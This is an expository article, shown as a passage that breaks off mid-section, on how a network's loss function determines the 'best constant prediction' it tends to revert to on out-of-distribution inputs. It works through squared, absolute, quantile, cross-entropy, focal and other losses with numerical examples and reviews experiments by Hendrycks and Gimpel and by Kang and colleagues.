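# What learned models predict far from their training data, and how the loss function sets it

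## What a default prediction is

A default prediction is the output a machine-learning model tends towards when its input contains no information it can use. A model returns an output for every input of the right size, including inputs that look nothing like its training examples. Its output for those inputs depends partly on the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training. Engineers usually choose this formula with ordinary inputs in mind.

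CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for image classifiers, consists of small colour photographs of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so a classifier trained on it receives 3,072 numbers and returns ten probabilities, one for each kind of object. If the input is 3,072 random numbers, which would look like television static on a screen, the right answer is that the picture shows none of the ten. The classifier has no output for that answer, and its ten probabilities must add up to 100% whatever the input.

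Hendrycks and Gimpel ran this test in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The classifier was overconfident about noise, giving its top class a probability of 77% on average, but it was usually more confident about real photographs. A randomly chosen test photograph had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 97% of the time. A classifier of handwritten digits did worse on both measures. Its top probability on noise averaged 91%, and a real digit had a higher top probability than a noise image only 90% of the time.

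### How a model turns an input into an output

A model is a function with adjustable numbers. The simplest example is a straight line, y = wx + b, whose slope w and intercept b a statistician tunes until the line runs close to a set of points. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, stresses that fitting a neural network is conceptually the same, though there are far more numbers to tune. People often call all these numbers weights. We write θ for all the weights together and f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x.

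Tuning needs a measure of error, and the loss function L supplies it: L(f, y) is the penalty for the output f when the correct label is y. With squared error, for instance, an output of 7 against a label of 10 costs 3² = 9. Over N training examples, the average training loss is

(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

and training changes θ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers this average. Statisticians know the same quantity as the empirical risk. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set it against the true risk, which is the average loss over the distribution that really generates the data and which nobody can compute directly. Only training examples enter the sum above. No term in it fixes the output for static, so whatever the classifier does with static is a by-product of how it learned to handle photographs.

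A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, adds one more number, the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. A popular activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a unit with weights 3 and −4 and a bias of 0.5 turns the inputs 2 and 1 into 6 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The inputs 1 and 2 give 3 − 8 + 0.5 = −4.5, which the ReLU replaces with zero. If both inputs are zero, only the bias of 0.5 is left. The main explanation researchers have proposed for default predictions relies on the biases, because they contribute the same amount whatever the input.

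In a classifier the last layer produces one raw score per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits a₁, a₂ and so on into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σ exp(aₖ)

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which is always positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results add up to one. Ten equal logits give 10% each. But exponentials grow fast, so if one logit exceeds the other nine by 3.4 and those nine are equal, it gets 77%. If it exceeds them by 4.5, it gets 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that classifiers seldom spread their probabilities evenly over the classes for a strange input because a small change in the logits is enough to make the softmax probabilities uneven.

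### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same distribution as the training inputs, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a slightly blurred photograph of a cat and a screen of static can both count as OOD, though the static is much further from the training data.

Much of the research deals with covariate shift, in which the inputs (statisticians call them covariates) change between training and use, but the rule that links input to label does not. P(x) changes, while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from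 daytime images and then has to work at night. Tamang and colleagues describe a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which "dog" is still the right output even though the dogs in the training set sat on grass.

A classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label to give a fox, and Tamang and colleagues class this separately, as semantic shift. Pure static has no correct label either. But if you gradually add noise to a photograph of an automobile, the image still has a correct label for much of the way, though the automobile gets harder to see. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses a series of such images to illustrate the central hypothesis of this subject, which it frames for covariate shift.

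### The best constant prediction

Suppose a model could not see its input at all. It would have to give the same output every time, and the output to pick would be the one with the lowest average training loss. This is the best constant prediction, the constant c that minimises

(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

The expression is the average training loss with c in place of f(xᵢ; θ), so it doesn't depend on the inputs. Anyone with the labels and the loss formula can compute c without training a model or looking at the images.

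Kang and colleagues call this output the "optimal constant solution", or OCS. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that it is optimal only among constants, so it can still be a poor prediction. For example, the CIFAR-10 training set holds exactly 5,000 images of each class, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, so the best constant under the usual classification loss is 10% for every class. The best constant depends on the loss; under squared error, it is the average label. A classifier that always predicted 10% for every class could do no better than name the same class every time, which would be right for one test photograph in ten. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested was wrong on only about one in twenty.

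In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that real networks pass close to this constant early in training, even on ordinary inputs. At that stage, their outputs already reflect how common each label is but hardly differ from one input to the next. People who practised a similar task over three days showed signs of the same early phase.

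Kang and colleagues' reversion hypothesis is that a trained neural network's outputs tend to move towards the best constant prediction as inputs become less like the training data. They restrict it to high-dimensional inputs, such as images with thousands of pixel values, and describe the constant as a "backup default output". In the automobile series, the classifier's average prediction moved closer to an even 10% for each class as the noise increased.

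We calculate the best constant, but we find the default prediction by running the model on inputs it cannot use. Nothing in the training procedure requires the two to agree. The hypothesis is that they often do, at least roughly, though predictions may move towards the best constant without reaching it. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier moved in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but its 77% on pure noise is still a long way from 10%. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when reversion will happen or how far it will go.

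### Three questions to keep apart

The loss and the labels define the best constant prediction. The loss alone doesn't determine whether a given model will predict that constant far from its training data, or whether doing so would be good. So even if the best constant is cautious, the model may not be cautious there.

The best constant prediction can be calculated without running the network. Kang and colleagues give an example in which two models trained on the same photographs have different constants. One is an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, whose constant is 10% for each class. The other predicts the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining (declining to answer). Each class is right for one photograph in ten, so the average reward for naming it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Under squared error, the best constant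 for this model is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining.

Whether a particular model's predictions approach its constant depends on the architecture, training and input, and has to be found by experiment rather than calculated. Rocha and colleagues point out that some networks' predictions move away from the constant instead. If a network predicts an unbounded quantity from a few input variables and has no normalisation layers (which keep the activations within a standard range), its output can continue in a straight line as the input moves away from the data, growing without limit. Softmax probabilities cannot exceed 100%, but they can still fail to approach the constant, because they can concentrate on a single class. Rocha and colleagues cite a result by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from the training data.

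Even a single trained model's predictions can move towards the best constant on some unfamiliar inputs and away from it on others. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the best constant, but adding impulse noise moved them further away and raised the estimated ages. The researchers were not sure why, but guessed that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The loss, labels and weights were the same in both tests, so none of these can explain the difference.

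When a model reverts to its default prediction, whether that is good depends on the decision made from its output. With the reward-predicting model, the system abstains, because abstaining earns 0 and the predicted reward for answering is −3.5. An ordinary classifier that reverts just as completely gives every class 10%, but a system that always acts on the top-scoring class will still name one. Under the same rewards, a blind guess among ten classes loses 3.5 on average.

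A constant can also be a poor outcome because people may not notice it. Rocha and colleagues consider it more dangerous than runaway growth in one respect, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value. Somebody would investigate if the age estimator returned 900 years for a blurred face, but the average age in its training set would pass for an ordinary estimate.

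## The best constant prediction under each loss

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay, and its training data contain ten patients, who stayed 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 26 days. Under squared error, the best constant prediction is the mean, 5 days. Under other common losses, the best constant for the same ten patients is 2 days or 26 days.

For every loss, we find the best constant c by writing the average loss as a function of c and looking for the point where its slope turns from negative to positive.

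### Losses for a single number

Under squared error, the average loss is (1/N) Σ (c − yᵢ)². Its slope is 2(c − ȳ), where ȳ is the mean of the labels, so the best constant is the mean, which is 5 days here. That is longer than eight of the ten stays, because one patient accounts for 26 of the 50 days. If that patient had stayed 260 days, the best constant would be 28.4. The reward of −3.5 in Kang and colleagues' abstaining model is the same kind of mean, taken over rewards.

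Under absolute error, |c − y|, the best constant is the median, which here can be anything from 2 to 3 days. Raising c slightly increases the error on every shorter stay and reduces it by the same amount on every longer one, so the slope of the average error is the number of shorter stays minus the number of longer ones, divided by N. At 5 days, eight stays are shorter and two are longer, so lowering c reduces the average error. Between 2 and 3 days, there are five stays on each side and the slope is zero. Every constant in this range has an average error of 3.4 days, compared with 4.4 for the mean. Stretching the longest stay to 260 days would not change which constants are best. When a range of constants ties like this, the loss does not determine which of them a trained network would give.

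A hospital planning beds may prefer a forecast that most stays will not exceed. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, gives such a forecast because it penalizes underestimates and overestimates at different rates. At the 90% level, each day of underestimate adds 0.9 to the loss and each day of overestimate adds 0.1. The slope of the average loss at a forecast c is therefore 0.1 times the share of stays below c, minus 0.9 times the share above. Between 6 and 26 days those shares are 90% and 10%, so the slope is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. Every forecast from 6 to 26 days is thus a 90% quantile of these stays and has the same minimum average loss. The range of possible defaults is this wide because only one patient in the data stayed longer than 6 days.

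Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, brings these results together in a general theory. A statistic such as the mean is "elicitable" if some loss has that statistic, and nothing else, as its best constant. The loss that does this need not be unique. Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild smoothness conditions, the losses that elicit the mean are exactly those of the form

φ(y) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(y − c)

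where φ is a function that curves upwards. Averaging over the labels and differentiating with respect to c gives φ″(c)(c − ȳ), which is zero at the mean whatever φ is. Taking φ(c) = c² gives squared error. Another choice gives y/c − log(y/c) − 1, a loss for positive quantities that economists use to judge forecasts of volatility. Its best constant for the hospital is also 5 days, so an engineer who swapped one for the other would change how the network trains but not the constant.

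Quantiles have a similar family of losses. Absolute error on the logarithms of the stays still gives a constant between 2 and 3 days, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the patients. But squared error on the logarithms gives the mean of the logarithms, which converts back to about 2.9 days, instead of the mean of the stays. Taking logarithms of skewed labels is routine before training, and with squared error it would cut the default here from 5 days to under 3.

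Percentage errors move the best constant further. Absolute percentage error, |c − y|/y, divides the error by the true stay, while relative error, |c − y|/c, divides it by the forecast. Gneiting shows that the best constant for both is a weighted median. For absolute percentage error, each stay has weight 1/y, so short stays count for most. The ten weights add up to 4.62. The two one-day stays contribute 2 of that, and the two-day stays take the running total past half, so the best constant is 2 days. For relative error, each stay has weight y. The nine shorter stays contribute only 24 of the total weight of 50, so the best constant is the longest stay, 26 days. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error. He warns that it favours severe underforecasts.

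He also ran a simulation in which constant forecasts beat a well-informed forecaster under some losses. The task was to predict the daily value of a volatile asset 100,000 times. One forecaster, the statistician, knew how the data arose and always gave the true expected value for the day. The pessimist gave 0.05 every day and the optimist gave 5. The statistician won easily under squared error, but the pessimist won narrowly under absolute error, with an average error of 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist won under relative error. The statistician lost under those two losses because the best forecast for each is a kind of median, not the mean. A forecaster who had the same information and gave the best forecast for each loss beat both constants.

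### Losses for a spread or a whole distribution

A single number does not tell the hospital how uncertain the forecast is. Many regression networks therefore output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and train on the Gaussian likelihood loss. In the form that Kang and colleagues use, it is

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

The second term penalizes large errors heavily when σ is small, and the first stops the network from making σ large everywhere. The best constant μ is the mean, as with squared error. With μ at 5 days, the average squared deviation of the ten stays is 51, and the average loss becomes log σ² + 51/σ². Its slope with respect to σ² is 1/σ² − 51/σ⁴, which is zero when σ² = 51. So the best constant forecast has a mean of 5 days and a variance of 51, or a standard deviation of about 7.1 days.

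The appendix by Kang and colleagues mistakenly gives the average squared deviation as the best constant for σ. That is the variance, and σ is its square root. Applied to the hospital, their formula would give a spread of 51 days. The error does not affect their argument that the spread of all the labels is usually much larger than the spread a network predicts for a familiar input, so reversion should make the network's forecasts less certain.

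The network has to output both numbers because no loss on a single output has the variance as its best constant for every set of labels. Osband showed in the 1980s that if two sets of labels share the value of an elicitable statistic, any mixture of them must share it too. The variance lacks this property. Ten stays of 1 day have a variance of zero, and so do ten stays of 9 days, but the twenty together have a variance of 16. Gneiting proves that there is also no such loss for conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst outcomes beyond some quantile, which is a popular measure of risk in finance.

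The Gaussian default also has the wrong shape. With mean 5 and standard deviation 7.1, it assigns a probability of about 24% to a stay of less than zero days. This error comes from the choice of a Gaussian, because a network that can output only a Gaussian can only match the mean and variance of the labels.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can recover the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the stay is at most x days. The score is

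CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals one if the patient left within x days and zero otherwise. This is a squared error at every threshold x, added up over all thresholds. At each threshold the best constant is the mean of the ones and zeros, which is the share of patients who left by then: 50% within 2 days, 80% within 4 and 90% within 6. Put together, these shares are the ten stays in their original proportions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call CRPS the most popular score in meteorology for quantities that take real values.

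The best constant under CRPS also depends on what the model can output. If the model outputs a single number, CRPS reduces to the absolute error (*ScoringBench*, 2026), so the best constant is again the median. Many forecasting models output an ensemble, a handful of possible outcomes, and training with CRPS usually uses a small, fixed number of these members (*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, 2026). For an ensemble of two equally weighted members, the formula above gives 2 and 4 days as the best constant pair for the hospital, and neither value reflects the 26-day stay. CRPS also scores one quantity at a time. A model that predicts both temperature and wind would have a best constant for each, but the loss would not determine how the two should vary together.

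### Losses for classes

For a classifier, suppose that 90 of 100 training scans are healthy and 10 show a tumour. The constant is now a pair of probabilities, p for healthy and 1 − p for tumour. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Its average over the scans is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

and the slope, −0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.9. With more classes the same algebra gives each class its share of the training labels. These shares are the label marginal, the overall frequency of each label when the inputs are ignored. Many sets of logits produce it, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In this example the healthy logit has to exceed the tumour logit by log 9, or about 2.2.

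The Brier score has the same best constant prediction. It sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, coded as one for the true class and zero for every other class. For each class, the constant that minimizes squared error is the mean of these ones and zeros, which is the class's frequency.

Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Always answering "healthy" is wrong on 10% of the scans and always answering "tumour" is wrong on 90%, so the best constant prediction is the most common class. Minimising this loss directly is computationally infeasible, so engineers train on a smoother substitute and often use zero-one loss only to report accuracy.

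Some classifiers replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, a design called one-versus-rest. Each output passes through a sigmoid, a function that maps a logit to a probability between 0 and 1, and trains on its own two-way cross-entropy. The best constant for each output is that class's frequency, which is 0.1% with 1,000 equally common classes. Softmax has the same best constant, but the sigmoid outputs are easier to read as "none of these" because they don't have to add up to 100%. Softmax gives 0.1% for every class when all the logits are zero, while a sigmoid gives 50% at zero and needs a logit of about −6.9 to reach 0.1%.

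Absolute error on probabilities adds up the gaps between prediction and label without squaring them. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, use it as one of the baselines for a new loss of their own. If the model gives the correct class a probability of p, the gap there is 1 − p, and the gaps on the other classes add up to another 1 − p, which makes 2(1 − p) in all. For the scans, the average of a constant prediction is therefore

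0.9 × 2(1 − p) + 0.1 × 2p = 1.8 − 1.6p

Expected absolute error is a straight line in the predicted probability, so its lowest point is at the end, with all the probability on healthy. If the two classes were equally common, the line would be flat and every constant would tie. Absolute error therefore gives either a fully confident default or no single default. When the target is a number, it gives the median, the constant least sensitive to an extreme patient.

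### Why cross-entropy and the Brier score agree

Both are proper losses. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Brier, in 1950, wanted a way of scoring forecasters that they could not play by reporting something other than their real estimates. Waghmare and Ziegel define it as follows. Suppose outcomes follow a distribution Q, and write S(P, Q) for the average loss of someone who forecasts P. The loss is proper if

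S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such rules as encouraging forecasters to be careful and honest.

Let Q be the label marginal, the distribution of the training labels. A constant prediction P has average training loss S(P, Q), which for a strictly proper loss is lowest at P = Q by definition. Cross-entropy, the Brier score and CRPS are all strictly proper, so Q is the best constant for each of them, provided the model can output it. The Gaussian likelihood loss also belongs to this group, as the counterpart of cross-entropy for continuous quantities, but its best constant gives only a mean and a variance because the model is limited to Gaussian distributions.

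Waghmare and Ziegel also give a theorem for predictions made from inputs. A strictly proper loss is lowest on average when the model gives the true probabilities for each input. For a group of scans that look alike, the target is the frequency of tumours in that group. If the scans carried no information about tumours, the target would be 10% for every scan. So the label marginal is also the correct answer for a model that has learned nothing from its inputs, as long as each label is as common in use as it was in training.

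Networks trained with different strictly proper losses can still differ. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, with limited data, such losses lead learning in different directions and are not equally easy to minimise. Switching from cross-entropy to the Brier score doesn't change the best constant prediction, but it may change how closely a network approaches it.

Absolute error on probabilities is not proper. If a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy, forecasting 90% gives an expected loss of 0.36, but forecasting 100% gives only 0.2. Generalised cross-entropy, which engineers use when some labels are wrong, lies between absolute error and ordinary cross-entropy. The loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The best constant prediction gives each class a probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1/(1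 − q). When q is 0.5, the frequencies are squared, so a 90/10 split becomes a prediction of 98.8/1.2.

Generative cross-entropy, a new loss that Zhan and colleagues propose, has no best constant prediction. It divides the probability that the model gives the correct class by the sum of the probabilities that the model gives that class across the training set, or in practice across a small batch, and takes −log of the result. If the model gives the same prediction for every input, each of the N terms in the sum equals the numerator, so the ratio is 1/N. The loss is therefore log N for every constant prediction that gives each class a nonzero probability.

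Zhan and colleagues nevertheless prove that their loss is strictly proper, under a condition they call completeness. The condition rules out data in which the true probabilities are the same for every input, which is the case a constant prediction is meant for. Their experiments suggest that a network can become less certain on unfamiliar images even when its loss has no unique best constant. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. With generative cross-entropy, a random house number had a more evenly spread prediction than a random CIFAR-10 test photograph 94.9% of the time, against 88.4% with ordinary cross-entropy. Absolute error, which also has no unique best constant on balanced classes, reached 91.6%. These figures compare the two kinds of photograph and do not measure how close the predictions came to an even 10% for each class.

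### How common modifications move the constant

Engineers often adjust cross-entropy when one class is rare or a network is overconfident. Most of these adjustments also change the best constant, though engineers rarely make them with unfamiliar inputs in mind.

| Training loss | Best constant (healthy / tumour) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or Brier score | 90% / 10% |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing of 0.1 | 86% / 14% |
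| Focal loss, exponent 1 | 77% / 23% |
| Cross-entropy weighted by 1/√frequency | 75% / 25% |
| Focal loss, exponent 2 | 69% / 31% |
| Cross-entropy weighted by 1/frequency | 50% / 50% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 98.8% / 1.2% |
| Absolute error on probabilities | 100% / 0% |

Class weights multiply the loss on each example by a number that depends on its label. With inverse-frequency weights, each healthy scan counts 1/0.9 times and each tumour scan 1/0.1 times, so the two classes contribute equally to the average and the best constant is 50/50. This follows from a theorem in Gneiting that a loss weighted by label elicits the same statistic as before, but from a reweighted set of labels. The same theorem gave the 2-day and 26-day constants under the percentage errors. It also applies to familiar inputs, so a network that learned its task perfectly would give a tumour probability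 of 90% to a scan with an even chance of showing a tumour. Leaving examples out gives them zero weight, so a constant calculated over only part of the data, such as the unfamiliar examples in a language model's fine-tuning set, can also differ from the constant for the whole.

Label smoothing changes the labels, not the loss. With smoothing of 0.1, the target keeps 90% of its weight on the correct class and shares the other 10% equally among all the classes, including the correct one. With two classes, the target is 95% healthy and 5% tumour for a healthy scan, and the reverse for a tumour scan. Cross-entropy is still proper, so the best constant is the average target, which gives healthy 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%. The shift is small because smoothing treats every label the same way, whether its class is common or rare.

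Focal loss is less obvious. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct class:

−(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is again the probability of the correct class and γ is the exponent. At a constant prediction of 90/10 with γ = 2, the factor is 0.1² = 0.01 for a healthy scan and 0.9² = 0.81 for a tumour scan. The tumour scans then supply nearly all of the loss, and raising their probability lowers the average. The average loss is 0.187 at 90/10 and reaches its minimum, 0.088, at about 69.4/30.6.

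Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any exponent above zero. With two classes, its best prediction always understates the probability of the likelier class, unless the true probabilities are 50/50 or 100/0. With many classes and a small exponent it can also overstate it. The order of the classes survives in every case, so a system that names the top class would still answer "healthy". They also derive a correction. Replace each output v by

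v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v]

and rescale the results to add up to 100%. For outputs of 69.4% and 30.6%, the formula gives 2.79 and 0.31, which rescale to 90% and 10%. The correction is exact only if the network has actually minimised the focal loss. On CIFAR-10, where their networks had overfitted the labels and become overconfident, applying it made the probabilities less accurate.

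That result helps explain why focal loss has a reputation for producing well-calibrated probabilities. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found that networks trained with it were less overconfident than networks trained with cross-entropy. They acknowledge that focal loss is not proper in general, but note that minimising it still gives the right answer when the target puts 100% on one class, as ordinary labels do. That holds for a single scan whose label is certain, but a constant prediction must be the same for all 100 scans, whose labels average 90/10. Focal loss can therefore do no harm on scans the network easily tells apart and still move the default prediction by 20 percentage points.

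When the classes are balanced, as in CIFAR-10, the best constant prediction is an even split under plain cross-entropy, and adding class weights, label smoothing or focal loss doesn't change it. Comparing these losses on balanced benchmarks therefore cannot show how they would change the default prediction on data where one class is rare.

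## Experiments that measure the drift towards the constant

In experiments published in 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their classifiers were far too confident about unfamiliar inputs, but usually less confident than they were about familiar ones. Only the first finding supported the view, held by many researchers, that neural networks give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues still described this view as the prevailing belief in machine learning in 2023.

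Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested realistic inputs, which are less extreme than random noise. Their CIFAR-10 classifier's top probability averaged 72% on photographs of scenes. A random CIFAR-10 test photograph had a higher top probability than a random scene 95% of the time. This 95% figure is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random out-of-distribution input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing would give 50%.

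The same thing happened with text. A simple linear classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative gave an average top probability of 62% on reviews of other products, which is low given that the minimum for two classes is 50%. The AUROC was again 95%. A network trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* averaged 93% on weblogs and 81% on tweets, which are less like newspaper prose. But confidence did not always fall further on inputs less like the training data. The digit classifier averaged 86% on handwritten characters that were not digits and 91% on Gaussian noise, though noise looks much less like a digit.

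In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel report also trying the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted probabilities and an even split as a score. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its detection results closely tracked those of the top probability. When the classes are balanced, an even split is the best constant prediction under cross-entropy, so this score already measured how far predictions were from the constant, although they used it only to detect unusual inputs.

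*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) later measured how confidence changed with increasing amounts of shift, comparing several ways of training a digit classifier. One was stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It gave the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, but on shifted digits its predictions had lower confidence and higher entropy, meaning they spread probability more evenly over the classes.

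### How Kang and colleagues set up the test

Kang and colleagues proposed the reversion hypothesis, under which falling confidence is one case of a more general pattern. To test it, they trained networks on eight datasets and ran them on test data that differed from the training data in various ways.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same classes with synthetic corruptions | ResNet20 |
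| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches, and renditions in other styles | ResNet50 |
| OfficeHome product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art of the same items | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | The same 17 classes, different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | The same 26 classes, different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| Skin lesion images | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
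| UTKFace portraits | Blurred portraits | VGG-style |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users, misclassified ones only | DistilBERT |

ResNet and VGG are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. DistilBERT is a compact example of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Kang and colleagues used cross-entropy for ordinary classification. They also trained models with squared error to predict the reward for each possible answer, using the same rewards as in the abstaining example. They used the Gaussian likelihood loss for the two datasets with numerical labels, where the networks estimated a person's age or the number of pixels that a skin lesion covers.

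The OOD score measures how unfamiliar a test set is by how well a second, much simpler model can distinguish it from the training data. A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet turned each image into a list of features. A linear classifier, trained on equal shares of both sets, then estimated the probability that the image came from the test set. The score is the average of this probability over the test images. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. For the reviews, a DistilBERT classifier estimated the probability.

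The other measurement was the distance between the predictions and the constant. For cross-entropy, this was the KL divergence

Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and qⱼ is its probability under the best constant. The researchers averaged it over the test set. With ten balanced classes, the distance is 2.30 for a prediction that gives one class 100%, and zero for an even split. A prediction that gives one class 77% and divides the rest equally among the other nine is at 1.26, so it has covered a little under half of the way. The Gaussian models used the KL divergence between two Gaussians, and the reward models used the squared difference between the predicted and constant rewards.

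Kang and colleagues plotted the distance between the predictions and the constant against the OOD score, with one point per test set, each based on five training runs. As the OOD score rose, the predictions came closer to the constant. They describe the trend as clear and relatively consistent across losses, networks, types of shift, and both image and text data. The exceptions they report include portraits with impulse noise and digits deliberately altered to mislead the classifier.

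Kang, Setlur and colleagues called an earlier workshop version of the paper *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. The final title uses "predictably" instead of "cautiously", which fits the results better because drift towards a known constant is predictable under any loss, but only some losses make it cautious.

### Could the outputs simply be getting smaller?

The classifier results may have a simpler explanation. If a network's logits shrink towards zero on unfamiliar inputs, softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities. When the classes are balanced, equal probabilities are also the best constant prediction, so the two explanations predict the same result.

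Models trained with a Gaussian likelihood can help distinguish reversion to the best constant from outputs that simply get smaller. Kang and colleagues trained networks with this loss on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, treating the label as a continuous number. They then rotated images of the digit 6 by increasing angles and added increasing noise to photographs of automobiles. The predicted variance rose with the shift, whereas it would have fallen if the outputs were simply getting smaller. Reversion would produce this rise because the best constant has a wide spread. If ten equally common classes are numbered from 0 to 9, it has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.9, far wider than the spread a network needs for a clearly written 6.

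The strength of this control depends on how the network represents the spread. Kang and colleagues write the standard deviation as a direct output, so a shrinking output would mean a narrower prediction. Many implementations output its logarithm instead. A logarithm of zero corresponds to a standard deviation of 1, so outputs that shrink towards zero could widen a prediction that started out narrower than that, but not as far as 2.9.

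The reward models provide a further check because their best constant is far from zero. It is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. On a familiar CIFAR-10 photograph, a perfect model predicts +1 for the right class, −4 for each of the other nine and 0 for abstaining, which is a squared distance of 22.5 from the constant. If all the outputs shrank to zero, their squared distance from the constant would rise to 122.5. In the experiment with noisy automobiles, the predicted rewards moved towards the constant.

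For the Gaussian models, a falling distance to the best constant is mostly evidence that the forecast's spread has widened. The hospital's best constant in the previous section had a mean of 5 days and a variance of 51. By the KL formula for Gaussians, a forecast with a mean of 3 days and a variance of 1 is at a distance of 1.51 from that constant. Moving the forecast's mean to 5 days reduces the distance only to 1.48, while keeping the mean at 3 and increasing the variance to 51 reduces it to 0.04.

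### Weaknesses of the two measurements

Kang and colleagues warn that the distance is informative only if the test sets contain roughly the same mix of labels. For the earlier classifier of scans, the best constant is 90% healthy and 10% tumour. A fully confident prediction of "healthy" is 0.11 from this constant, and a fully confident "tumour" is 2.30 from it. A classifier that is certain and correct about every scan would therefore have an average distance of 0.33 on a test set with 10% tumours, and 0.11 on a test set with none. Its predictions would appear to have moved towards the constant, although it was equally certain about every scan in both sets.

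The OOD score can also be high when the shift is harmless. Kang and colleagues describe a test set that is a subset of the training data whose examples all share one feature, such as only the red automobiles. A simple classifier could easily distinguish this subset from the full training set, but the network would still do well on it because it was trained on those photographs. The score also cannot exceed 1, so sketches and television static could both reach the maximum, though the static is much further from any photograph.

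The Amazon result is the weakest evidence of the eight. To amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about their mistakes even without a shift. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on ordinary film reviews, a correctly classified review had a higher top probability than a misclassified one 82% of the time. Selecting the mistakes would therefore bring the average prediction closer to the constant even if the users stayed the same. Amazon was also the only text dataset, so the evidence for reversion is much better for images than for language.

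### Wider predictions that are still too narrow

A network can become less certain as inputs get less like its training data and still be badly overconfident. The skin lesion dataset comes from a benchmark in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023). The paper tests ten methods that attach a 90% prediction interval to each estimate, including networks trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss. If the intervals are reliable, 90% of them contain the true value. For a Gaussian prediction, the interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

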